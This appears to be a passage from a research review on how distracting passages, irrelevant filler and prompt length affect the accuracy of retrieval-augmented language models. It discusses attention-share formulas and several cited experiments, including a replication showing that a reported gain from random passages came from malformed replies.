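In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) ran a similar test on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The evidence was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the river's code. Liu filled the rest of the prompt with either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing sentences in the same form as the evidence. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with neutral text at 32,000 tokens, but 11% to 21% of the time with competing sentences at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

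Nearly all of that damage came from sentences that gave the river a second code. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when the competing sentences were all about other things, such as a mountain's code, and 25% to 52% when at least one gave another code for the river. But nothing in such a prompt shows which code is right, so if one sentence gives a second code, even a perfect reader could only guess and would be right half the time. The test therefore measures the effect of contradiction alone, without the dates, sources and context that help a reader choose between real documents.

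Another test by Ghaffari and colleagues has the same limitation. Gemma-3-4B answered all questions correctly when the other sentences gave a "backup code", but 0% to 7% of them when those sentences repeated the evidence sentence with a different number.

A shared format barely mattered in Liu's test but did the most harm in the main result of Ghaffari and colleagues. The amount of text may explain this apparent conflict. Liu could measure the effect of format alone only in short prompts, because every prompt of 4,000 tokens or more happened to contain a rival code. Ghaffari and colleagues used 299 records in the same format, and even then the two larger models lost only 3 and 11 points. A shared format may do slight harm that becomes visible only with hundreds of documents.

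### Choosing text that adds only length

The length effect is harder to isolate than the competition effect, because filler text may affect the model in ways other than adding length. Du and colleagues tried to avoid this by blocking the model from attending to the filler, and accuracy still fell. Liu repeated their test on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions and found a similar drop of 11 to 18 points with 30,000 blocked tokens.

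Liu then tried the same method on the secret-code task. Blocking 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same numbers visible did not lower it. Blocking probably hurts accuracy because it leaves a long gap between the positions of the evidence and the question, and such gaps did not occur in the model's training. Since blocking can itself lower accuracy, the loss that Du and colleagues found with blocked filler may not be purely an effect of length.

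Blank space is also a poor choice of filler. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% when Liu blocked that text, and 36.0% when the filler was blank space. Irrelevant documents made of ordinary prose are a more realistic baseline than any of these. Liu did not test visible neutral text on the exam questions beyond 4,000 tokens, so longer prompts may still make reasoning harder whatever they contain.

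### Changing the number of documents at a fixed length

A swap also has to keep the number of documents the same. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), a different team from Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, showed why in *More Documents, Same Length*. They used two sets of multi-step questions: MuSiQue, with 20 passages per question, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with 10. One example question asks for the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. Answering it requires one passage for the host city, St. Louis, another for its state, Missouri, and a third for the temperature there.

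The researchers removed some of the distracting passages and lengthened the rest with text from the Wikipedia pages they came from, until the prompt had its original token count. The facts needed for the answer stayed in roughly the same positions. For MuSiQue, they cut the number of documents from 20 to 15, 10, 8 and finally the 2 to 4 that were needed.

Most of the eight models did better with fewer documents. Their token F1 scores improved by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and by 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Qwen2.5 was the exception, with similar scores at every document count. The models scored at most 0.08 without documents, so memory can't explain the results.

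Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long prompt. A reader of 20 short passages has to work out which ones belong together, and more of them may disagree. But the prompts with fewer documents may also have had an advantage because their passages were longer. The text added to a needed passage comes from the same page, so it may repeat or clarify the fact the reader needs. Text added to a distracting passage is also less likely to be about the question than the passage itself, which the dataset's creators chose for its relation to the question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from distracting text competing less with the needed passages.

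Replacing four short distracting documents with one long irrelevant document would change the number of documents as well as their type, so the swap would not be matched even if the token count stayed the same.

### Swapping out the oracle document

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the top five BM25 passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions. They chose one passage as the target, preferably one that the model said it had used and that the dataset marks as necessary. They then removed the target, replaced it with a related passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. They repeated the test with GPT-5.2 on 100 questions.

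| Reader | Original five | Target removed | Target replaced | Target duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

Replacing the passage lowered accuracy about as much as removing it. The difference was three questions out of 200 for Qwen and one out of 100 in the other direction for GPT-5.2. The loss therefore came almost entirely from the missing evidence. In a separate run without any documents, Qwen answered 22.0% correctly, so losing one passage out of five removed most of the benefit of retrieval.

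In another run, on about 99 questions, Jain and Vedam compared three substitutes: a random passage, the one most similar to the question, and the one most similar to the passage it replaced. Correctness was 35.4% with all three. They describe this as a fall from 58.5%, but that baseline comes from the 200-question run, in which replacement gave 27.0%, so the fall on these questions may have been larger or smaller. The comparison between the three substitutes doesn't depend on the baseline.

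The type of document may still matter once the oracle document is gone. The other four passages were still the highest-ranked results for the question, so the prompt contained plenty of related text whichever substitute the researchers chose. The score also counts abstentions as errors, so it would miss a difference that Yeh and Li found when they gave readers a single useless passage. Distracting passages mostly produced more wrong answers, and random ones more abstentions.

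The other passage that a HotpotQA question needs also often remained in the prompt. For 51 questions with both needed passages among the five, Jain and Vedam removed each one separately, then both together. Token F1 fell by 0.205 and 0.186 when one passage was removed and by 0.493 when both were. In 14% of cases, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer wrong. A "distracting alone" condition should therefore leave out every document the question needs.

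### What a swap leaves uncontrolled

Two sets of documents of equal length can still differ in ways that affect answer correctness. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* shuffled five other passages with up to five evidence passages for each of 500 TriviaQA questions, then gave Mistral-7B the first five. The model answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when the added passages came from other questions and 41.6% when they were invented passages that asserted a wrong answer.

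The 30-point gap is large, but the two kinds of passage differed in more than their relation to the question. A language model wrote the invented passages, each with two or three fluent sentences that stated a false answer directly. The others were excerpts from web pages and Wikipedia articles, cut at 1,000 characters. The reader might have relied more on the invented passages because of their style or directness. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the invented passages were probably shorter. Taking both types from the same collection, as Repantis and colleagues did, largely removes the difference in style. Luo and colleagues went further by using the same documents in both roles.

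The position of the evidence is another source of error. The single-pass experiment shuffled the passages separately for its two conditions, so the evidence for a given question could be in different places. Luo and colleagues fixed the source document's position for each combination of question and condition, so it may also differ between the distracting and random versions of a prompt. These differences tend to average out over many questions, but they add noise, and position can matter more than type. With 18 distracting passages in the 2024 experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama2 scored about 20 points lower when the oracle passage was in the middle than when it was nearest the question. If one condition had the oracle passage nearest the question, rather than in the middle, in an extra 10% of its prompts, that alone would make the scores differ by about 2 points, which is more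 than the average gap between document types in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

Token counts depend on the reader, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In Liu's experiment, a four-digit code was five tokens for Qwen and three for Llama. Repantis and colleagues matched their passages by words, and the prompts with 19 distracting passages averaged 1,487 tokens for Phi-2 and 1,519 for Qwen. Rare names and technical terms usually split into more tokens than everyday words, so distracting documents about a technical subject can contain more tokens than irrelevant ones with the same number of words. Page counts measure length even less accurately. When Luo and colleagues added four documents, the distracting prompts had fewer pages than the random ones, typically 123 against 135, but more characters.

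Hidden answers are harder to rule out. Repantis and colleagues removed passages that contained the answer's wording, which doesn't catch a paraphrase. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 try to answer each question from a candidate document's title and abstract, and discarded the document if the model succeeded. They also searched the documents for the answer's wording, reviewed 274 items by hand, and flagged 42 of those for repair. An answer deep inside a 40-page report could still escape both the model's check and the search if the report worded it differently from the accepted answer.

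Such leaks mostly occur among the distracting documents, which makes the competition effect look smaller than it is. The "distracting alone" condition is a partial check for leaks. If a reader answers more questions correctly with those documents than with none, some of the documents probably contain the answer or a strong hint. A lower score doesn't rule out leaks, because a reader that abstains or follows a wrong answer may score below its closed-book accuracy even when a few documents leak.

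## Why does a small share of distracting documents do most of the damage?

When Repantis and colleagues replaced 15 of 19 distracting passages with low-ranked ones, their readers recovered less than a quarter of the lost correctness, perhaps because the remaining four caused most of the harm. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) found a similar pattern in much longer prompts. When they raised the share of distracting passages from 0% to 100% while keeping the prompt length fixed, accuracy usually fell steeply at first and then levelled off.

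### The drop ratio

The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. Each prompt contained an oracle passage shuffled among other passages of 100 to 150 tokens, for a total of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The distracting passages came from a BM25 search, and GPT-4o mini removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the prompt was either random Wikipedia passages or repeated filler text beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Each combination of settings had 200 questions, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies.

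The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated filler.

| Reader | 0% distracting | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

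The drop ratio is the part of the total loss that occurs over the first tenth:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every added passage did the same harm, the ratio would be 0.1. Gao and colleagues report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, but their accuracy scores give 22.5 / 35.5, or 0.63. The reported 0.58 matches the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B.

With the repeated filler at 128,000 tokens, the ratio is above 0.1 for all sixteen combinations of reader and question set, and the median is 0.67. At 4,000 tokens the median is 0.38, and the pattern sometimes disappears. Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% on Natural Questions with no distracting passages and 89.5% with a tenth, which gives a ratio of −0.08. Qwen2.5-7B had a ratio of −0.21 on the same set at 16,000 tokens, with random passages as filler.

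The ratio is also unreliable when the total loss is small. On HotpotQA with random passages at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 69.0% with no distracting passages and 69.5% when every passage except the oracle was distracting, so it had no overall loss. In the same setting, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.5 points over the first tenth but 1 point overall, which gives a meaningless ratio of 5.5.

### A small share can be a large number

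At 128,000 tokens, a tenth of the passages is about 100, far more than the five or ten that many retrieval systems return. Gao and colleagues' accuracy scores can also be compared by the number of distracting passages instead of their share. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over the four question sets, with the repeated filler. The passage counts are estimates, assuming 125 tokens per passage.

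| Distracting passages | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 to 13 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
| about 100 to 130 | – | – | 78.1 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 70.5 |

In the first row, the share of distracting passages falls from 40% at 4,000 tokens to 1% at 128,000, but accuracy hardly changes until the longest prompt. So for this reader, the number of distracting passages predicts accuracy better than their share does, at least up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, prompt length itself also seems to reduce accuracy.

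The first distracting passages still do more harm per passage than later ones. At 16,000 tokens, the first 13 or so lowered the average score by 5.6 points, about 0.4 per passage, and the next 115 lowered it by 7.5 points, about 0.07 per passage.

### How attention divides up the prompt

Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by how language models use attention. A model contains many small units called attention heads. Before the model writes its next token, each head scores every earlier token on how well it matches the current position. The head then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The resulting weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the head's output. Since the total is fixed, extra weight on one passage leaves less for the others.

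In one of the paper's illustrations, the oracle passage has a score of 9, a distracting passage 8 and a filler passage 1. If we treat each passage as a single token, the oracle passage gets 97% of the attention when the other 100 passages are all filler. Its share falls to 21% when 10 of them are distracting and to 2.6% when all 100 are. The first 10 distracting passages therefore reduce the oracle passage's share by 76 percentage points, and the other 90 reduce it by less than 19.

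The general formula follows from the same sum. Suppose the oracle passage has T_g tokens, each with score z. The other passages have T_d tokens in total. A share p of these are in distracting passages and score Δₕ less than the oracle tokens, while the rest are filler and score Δₑ less. The question and instructions have T_o tokens, which score Δₒ less. The attention on the oracle passage is

α(p) = T_g eᶻ / [T_g eᶻ + (1 − p)T_d e^(z − Δₑ) + pT_d e^(z − Δₕ) + T_o e^(z − Δₒ)]

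Dividing the top and bottom by T_g eᶻ gives

α(p) = 1 / [1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c]

where a = (T_d / T_g)e^(−Δₑ), b = (T_d / T_g)e^(−Δₕ) and c = (T_o / T_g)e^(−Δₒ). These are the amounts of attention that pure filler, pure distracting text and the remaining text would take, relative to the oracle passage.

Distracting text scores closer to the oracle passage than filler does, so Δₕ is smaller than Δₑ and b is larger than a. If D(p) stands for the denominator, 1 + a + c + p(b − a), the first and second derivatives are

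α′(p) = −(b − a) / D(p)²

α″(p) = 2(b − a)² / D(p)³

The first derivative is negative, so attention on the oracle passage always falls as p rises. The second derivative is positive, so the curve is convex, falling fastest at the start and then flattening.

When a is much larger than 1 + c, the formula simplifies to

α(p) / α(0) ≈ 1 / [1 + p(b/a − 1)]

and the shape depends only on b/a, which equals e^(Δₑ − Δₕ). Suppose the two kinds of text differ by 4 in score, so that b/a = e⁴, or 54.6. At p = 0.1, the ratio is 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 53.6) = 0.157, which means that a tenth of distracting text has removed about 84% of the attention.

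| Share of distracting text | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention left, relative to the start | 100% | 65% | 27% | 16% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The published derivation drops the oracle passage's length, T_g, from a and b on the grounds that the passage is short compared with the rest. This doesn't change b/a, so the simplified curve keeps its shape. But it makes a and b too large, by a factor of about 125 for a 125-token passage, and the simplified curve applies only if the corrected a is still much larger than 1. The full formula is decreasing and convex either way.

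### What the measured scores add

To test the explanation, Gao and colleagues measured the scores inside Llama-3.1-8B, using only its retrieval heads, the small set of heads that find relevant text in a long prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that a model with these heads disabled gave a fluent but wrong answer, "go to the beach", when asked about a text that recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

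Researchers first identified retrieval heads by looking for heads that copy words from the prompt into the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this method can miss heads that handle paraphrase or reasoning. Gao and colleagues adapted the paper's alternative, which ranks heads by how much attention the question's tokens give to the oracle passage. They chose the heads using 50 questions and measured them on another 150.

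Filler passages had attention scores about 7 to 10 below the oracle passage's, and distracting passages had scores 2 to 3 below. The average gap between filler and distracting passages was 5.83, so each distracting token took about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. The gap was 8.0 when 1% of the passages were distracting and 4.1 when 90% were, so the first distracting passages added have an even larger effect than they would if the ratio were fixed.

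With these scores and an oracle passage of 125 tokens, the corrected a is below 1 even at 128,000 tokens, so the simplified curve doesn't apply. The full formula still gives a steep initial drop. If irrelevant text scores 8.5 below the oracle passage and distracting documents score 2.5 below it, the oracle passage's share of attention falls from 83% to 10% as the distracting share rises from zero to a tenth, ignoring the question and instructions. These margins are for the repeated filler, however, and random Wikipedia passages probably score higher.

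### Why attention is not accuracy

Accuracy falls proportionally less than attention. The attention loss is 84% or more, but on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost only a sixth of its accuracy as the share of distracting documents rose from zero to a tenth. Accuracy holds up better because a reader model has many heads and layers, may have learned the answer in training, and needs only enough information from the passage to choose the right words.

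Liu measured attention and performance in the same 126,473 trials of the secret-code task. Attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the correct code fell, depending on the model, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. The relation was far from proportional. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability barely fell until attention on the evidence had dropped to about 0.35, roughly half its level in a short prompt. Below that point, it fell sharply.

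A threshold of this kind could explain why the pattern sometimes doesn't hold in short prompts. If the oracle passage starts with a lot of attention, the reader's accuracy may not drop until several distracting passages are added. Liu observed attention but didn't alter it, so the results show that attention predicts failure, not that it causes failure.

Gao and colleagues divided Llama-3.1-8B's attention scores by 0.9, which widens the differences between them and should therefore favour the oracle passage. Accuracy fell at every share of distracting passages, so moving more attention to the right passage did not by itself produce more correct answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change disrupted a model trained with the usual scores.

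### One strong rival may be enough

Ghaffari and colleagues, whose paper also compared 300 records at a fixed length, base their explanation on the single highest-scoring distractor, because a larger set of distractors is more likely to include an unusually strong one. The formula of Gao and colleagues instead adds up the attention taken by all the distracting text.

They assume that the oracle item's score is at most γ and that the N distractors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The reader needs to give the oracle item at least a share ρ of its attention. If it doesn't, its chance of a correct answer is at most a₀, the accuracy it could reach by guessing or from memory. Under these assumptions, the accuracy A(N) has an upper limit:

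A(N) ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(t/σ)ᴺ, where t = γ + τ log[(1 − ρ)/ρ]

Here τ is the temperature, which divides the scores and is normally 1, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The proof uses the fact that a single distractor with a score above t is enough to push the oracle item's attention below ρ. The probability that one distractor scores below t is Φ(t/σ), and because the scores are independent, the probability that all N do is Φ(t/σ)^N.

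For example, if t = 3σ and a₀ = 0, each distractor has only a 0.13% chance of exceeding t, but accuracy can be at most 97% with 20 distractors, 87% with 100 and 26% with 1,000. To keep this limit constant as the number of distractors N grows, the oracle item's score has to rise roughly in proportion to √(2 log N).

Under this account, the limit falls steeply at first only if the distractors are strong. In the example, the first 100 of 1,000 distractors cause 17% of the total fall, not much more than the 10% they would cause if the decline were linear. At t = 2σ, they cause 90% of it. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so a reader can do much worse.

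The scores of retrieved passages are likely to rise and fall together, because the passages all resemble the same question and often one another. If so, the formula's assumption of independence is wrong, and a hundred passages offer fewer separate chances of a strong rival than the formula implies. Ghaffari and colleagues tested their assumptions on Gemma-3-4B and found that the scores did not follow a normal distribution. They found no clear dependence among 20 or 50 distractors, but strong dependence among 100. In Llama-3-8B, dependence was already detectable with 50. Even so, the average top score in Llama was within 7% of √(2 log N). Ghaffari and colleagues treat the theorem as a diagnostic tool, not a way to predict a particular model's accuracy.

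Another of their experiments seems to show the first-drop pattern clearly. Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code among 50 other sentences, k of which repeated the evidence sentence with a different number. There were 15 trials at each k. The last row shows the expected accuracy of picking one of the competing codes at random.

| Rival codes (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
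| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice, 1/(k + 1) | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

The two rows match about as closely as 15 trials allow. As in the task used by Liu, nothing in the prompt identifies the right code, so even a reader with perfect attention would produce this curve. The curve is therefore weak evidence about ordinary distracting passages.

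### What filtering recovers

If a few distracting passages cause most of the harm, removing only some of the distracting passages should help little. Gao and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by shortening prompts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in two ways. In one, they started with 80% distracting and 20% random passages and removed only distracting ones. In the other, they started with 20% distracting and 80% random passages and removed only random ones.

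Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both sets until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens, when 44% of the passages in the first set and 56% in the second were distracting. Accuracy diverged only in the last step, to 27,000 tokens, when distracting passages made up 3% of the first set and 97% of the second. The first set scored higher. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from filtering comes from the shorter prompt, and that removing distracting passages has a clear benefit of its own only when almost none are left.

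The attention formula doesn't predict all of these results. Removing random passages left about 200 distracting ones in place. If random passages took as little attention as the repeated filler, removing them should have made almost no difference. Either a longer context lowers accuracy in some other way, or random passages also compete for attention. Without any distracting passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly at 128,000 tokens with the repeated filler and 49.0% with random passages, which is consistent with both explanations.

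In another test, they shortened the prompts while keeping the share of distracting passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose along similar curves for all three shares, and they describe this as the pure effect of length. But because the share was fixed, shortening the prompts also removed about four fifths of the distracting passages.

The main experiment gives a rough idea of how much each change contributes. Take a prompt of 128,000 tokens in which 40% of the passages are distracting and the rest are repeated filler. Reducing the share to 10% leaves about 100 distracting passages at the same length. Cutting the prompt to 32,000 tokens then removes only filler, because 40% of the shorter prompt is also about 100 passages. Averaged over the four question sets, the two changes had these effects:

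| Reader | 128K tokens, 40% distracting | 128K, 10% | 32K, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 42.1 | 57.8 |

For both readers, about a third of the gain comes from having fewer distracting passages and the other two thirds from the shorter prompt. This supports the conclusion that length matters more than distracting passages in very long prompts.

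Gao and colleagues advise builders to value precision over recall, so that fewer distracting passages enter the prompt. But a stricter search can also exclude the oracle document. Ghaffari and colleagues measured this trade-off with GPT-4.1 on 100 HotpotQA questions, comparing the full prompt with the 16 passages that BM25 ranked highest. When the full prompt was up to 32,000 tokens long, keeping only these passages made no measurable difference. At 512,000 tokens, it raised exact match from 59.5% to 70.9% on the questions for which it kept all the evidence. But it lost some of the evidence for 21% of the questions, so the overall gain was only 2 points. Keeping 192 passages lost evidence for 7% of the questions and raised the overall gain to 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

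*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) includes a way to shorten prompts without losing evidence. One of its tests, BABILong, hides simple facts about people and objects in prose from old books. Arjmandi cut each prompt to a quarter of its length, either by deleting the middle or by deleting only book prose, which kept every fact. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

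| Reader | Middle deleted | Only prose deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.8 | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −43.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −61.3 | +1.7 |

Deleting the middle of the prompt kept all the facts in fewer than 1% of prompts, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of length. The careful deletion helped the two weaker models and made no significant difference to the others. Arjmandi attributes the lack of difference to a ceiling, which is plausible for GPT-5.5 at 93% but not for Opus at 72%. The book prose is irrelevant rather than distracting text by the definition used here, so the gains show how much a model can improve when the prompt is shortened but the distracting text is unchanged.

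### What this means for a partial swap

The matched swap by Repantis and colleagues seems to understate competition, but this is still an inference because they did not replace all 19 distracting passages. If each of the 19 did equal harm, replacing 15 would recover 15/19 of the competition effect, so Phi-2's gain of 6.0 points would imply a full effect of 7.6 points. If the first few do most of the harm, the full effect is larger. For example, with b/a = e⁴, reducing the distracting passages from 19 to 4 would restore only about 6% of the attention they had taken from the oracle passage.

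Other evidence suggests a smaller correction. The prompts had only about 1,500 tokens, and the first-drop pattern was already weaker and less regular at 4,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores also declined only gradually as Repantis and colleagues added 80-word distracting passages. Replacing 5, 10, 15 and then all 19 passages at the same length would show how large the correction should be for these reader models.

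## Do irrelevant documents hurt, help or make no difference?

When the oracle document is in the prompt, adding a few irrelevant documents usually reduces a recent reader's accuracy only slightly, but published results range from a 35% gain to severe losses. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between experiments in the reader, the length of the prompt, the position of the evidence and the replies allowed.

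### The experiment in which random passages helped

Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama2 the top results of an ordinary search, which might not contain the answer, and put random passages in front of them. The table shows the percentage of 2,889 questions from Natural Questions that Llama2 answered correctly with four retrieved passages alone and with 15 random ones added.

| Search method | Source of the random text | Before | After |
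|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Wikipedia | 18.7 | 25.3 |
| Contriever | Reddit posts | 18.7 | 27.9 |
| Contriever | random words | 18.7 | 26.3 |
| BM25 | Wikipedia | 20.3 | 29.3 |

The paper's best-known figure, a 35% relative improvement, comes from the first row and equals 6.6 percentage points. The other three rows show larger gains. Random words carry no useful information, so the benefit can't depend on the content of the added text.

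The effect of random passages depended on how many were added. With only one retrieved passage, adding one random passage lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 13.1%. Accuracy was still below 16.2% with five random passages but rose above it with eight.

The four Contriever passages contained the answer's wording for 48% of the questions, but Llama2 answered only 19% correctly. A model that makes so little use of its passages may improve for reasons unrelated to the evidence in them, such as a change in the form of its replies.

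In a second experiment, where every prompt contained the oracle passage, random passages helped much less and in many cases seriously reduced accuracy. The table gives Llama2's accuracy in percent.

| Random passages | Oracle nearest the question | Oracle in the middle | Oracle furthest from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 48.6 | – | 47.3 |
| 4 | 52.2 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
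| 8 | 56.1 | 37.3 | 31.1 |
| 14 | 58.6 | 33.7 | 35.3 |
| 18 | 55.9 | 29.8 | 34.7 |

Llama2's largest gain was 2.2 points, with 14 random passages and the oracle passage nearest the question. When the oracle passage was in either of the other two positions, every number of random passages lowered accuracy, by up to 27 points. Random passages were much less harmful than distracting ones. With 18 distracting passages, accuracy was 18 points lower than with random ones when the oracle passage was nearest the question, and 11 to 12 points lower in the other positions.

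The effect was mixed for the other readers. With the oracle passage nearest the question, eight random passages raised MPT's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.1%, but lowered Phi-2's by 2 points and Falcon's by 6. Cuconasu and colleagues write that MPT improved in all settings, but its accuracy fell to 15.7% when the oracle passage was in the middle of eight random ones.

Cuconasu and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why random passages helped, based on the entropy of attention, which is low when a model concentrates its attention on a few tokens and high when it spreads it out. Earlier research had linked very low entropy to degenerate output. Random passages tripled the entropy, and they suggest that this kept Llama2 from degenerating in that way. But any added text would probably raise entropy, because it gives attention more tokens to spread over. Distracting passages lengthen the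 prompt just as much, yet they lowered accuracy, so higher entropy alone may not explain the benefit.

### Why the gain disappeared

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) first repeated the original experiments and got nearly the same numbers. Adding 15 random passages to four Contriever passages raised Llama2's accuracy from 18.7% to 26.1%. The paper then varied the conditions one at a time, always with the oracle passage nearest the question.

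The original experiments cut off every reply at 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues raised that cutoff to 100 tokens, removed the prompt's five-token limit and its "NO-RES" option, and put the prompt in the chat format each model was trained on. The table shows accuracy with the oracle passage alone and with 14 random passages added.

| Reader | Original prompt: alone | Original prompt: 14 random | Revised prompt: alone | Revised prompt: 14 random |
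|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

All five readers scored higher under the revised prompt, and adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Under the original prompt, random passages had raised Llama3's score by 53 points because they made malformed replies less common. With the oracle passage alone, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)".

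Changing only the prompt to the chat format reversed Llama3's result. With the original 15-token limit still in place, 14 random passages lowered its accuracy from 67.5% to 35.2%, because more of its replies were cut off before they reached the answer. One reply to a question about the surname Mora stopped at "The answer can be found in Document [20971040](Title: M". The same kinds of passages could therefore raise Llama3's accuracy by 53 points or lower it by 32, depending on the prompt format.

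This is strong evidence that the form of the replies can create a false benefit, but the revised test has its own bias. It counts a reply as correct if it contains the answer, and a reader allowed 100 tokens can copy much of a 100-word passage. If the oracle passage is the only one provided, copying it will often produce the answer. Some of the small losses from random passages may come from readers copying one of them instead of the oracle.

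The role of compression is less clear. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the effect persists without the 4-bit compression used in 2024. Uncompressed MPT did improve, from 17.5% to 27.0% with eight random passages. But uncompressed Llama2 fell from 60.9% to 43.7% with eight and scored 53.6% with 14. In the later uncompressed run shown in the table, it scored 61.0% with 14. The researchers changed the software that ran the models between the two runs but describe the effect of that change as negligible, so the 7-point difference remains unexplained.

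They also tested the newer readers only with the oracle passage present. The 35% gain occurred with retrieved passages that may lack the answer, and they repeated that experiment only with Llama2 and the original prompt. Malformed or truncated replies probably explain part of that gain too, but the replication doesn't show how much.

### How an unrelated sentence weakens a memorized answer

Kukreja and colleagues measured a subtler kind of harm. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. They recorded the score of the correct next word in an unfinished sentence, then put another sentence in front and measured the change. For "The capital of Germany is", the score of "Berlin" changed as follows:

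| Added text | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about Paris helps because it is a worked example of the task. The longer sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement does, even though it contains no other answer.

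A lower score for the correct word doesn't necessarily change the model's choice, because the scores of competing words may fall too. The next table gives average changes over all the facts, for a short unrelated sentence and for an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. The lead is the correct word's score minus its strongest competitor's.

| Model | Sentence: score | Sentence: lead | Paragraph: score | Paragraph: lead |
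|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama, the short sentence lowered the correct word's score by 1.45 but its lead over its strongest competitor by only 0.28, so most of the drop affected both words. The short sentence helped Qwen. The paragraph reduced the lead in all five models, which is better evidence of harm than the drop in the raw score.

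Kukreja and colleagues trace the harm through the model. The model retrieves associations for both "Germany" and "Computers", and the unrelated sentence leaves the information about Germany intact. Some attention heads then copy words from the unrelated sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word. Other heads respond to words of the right type, such as a city, and are mostly unaffected by the sentence.

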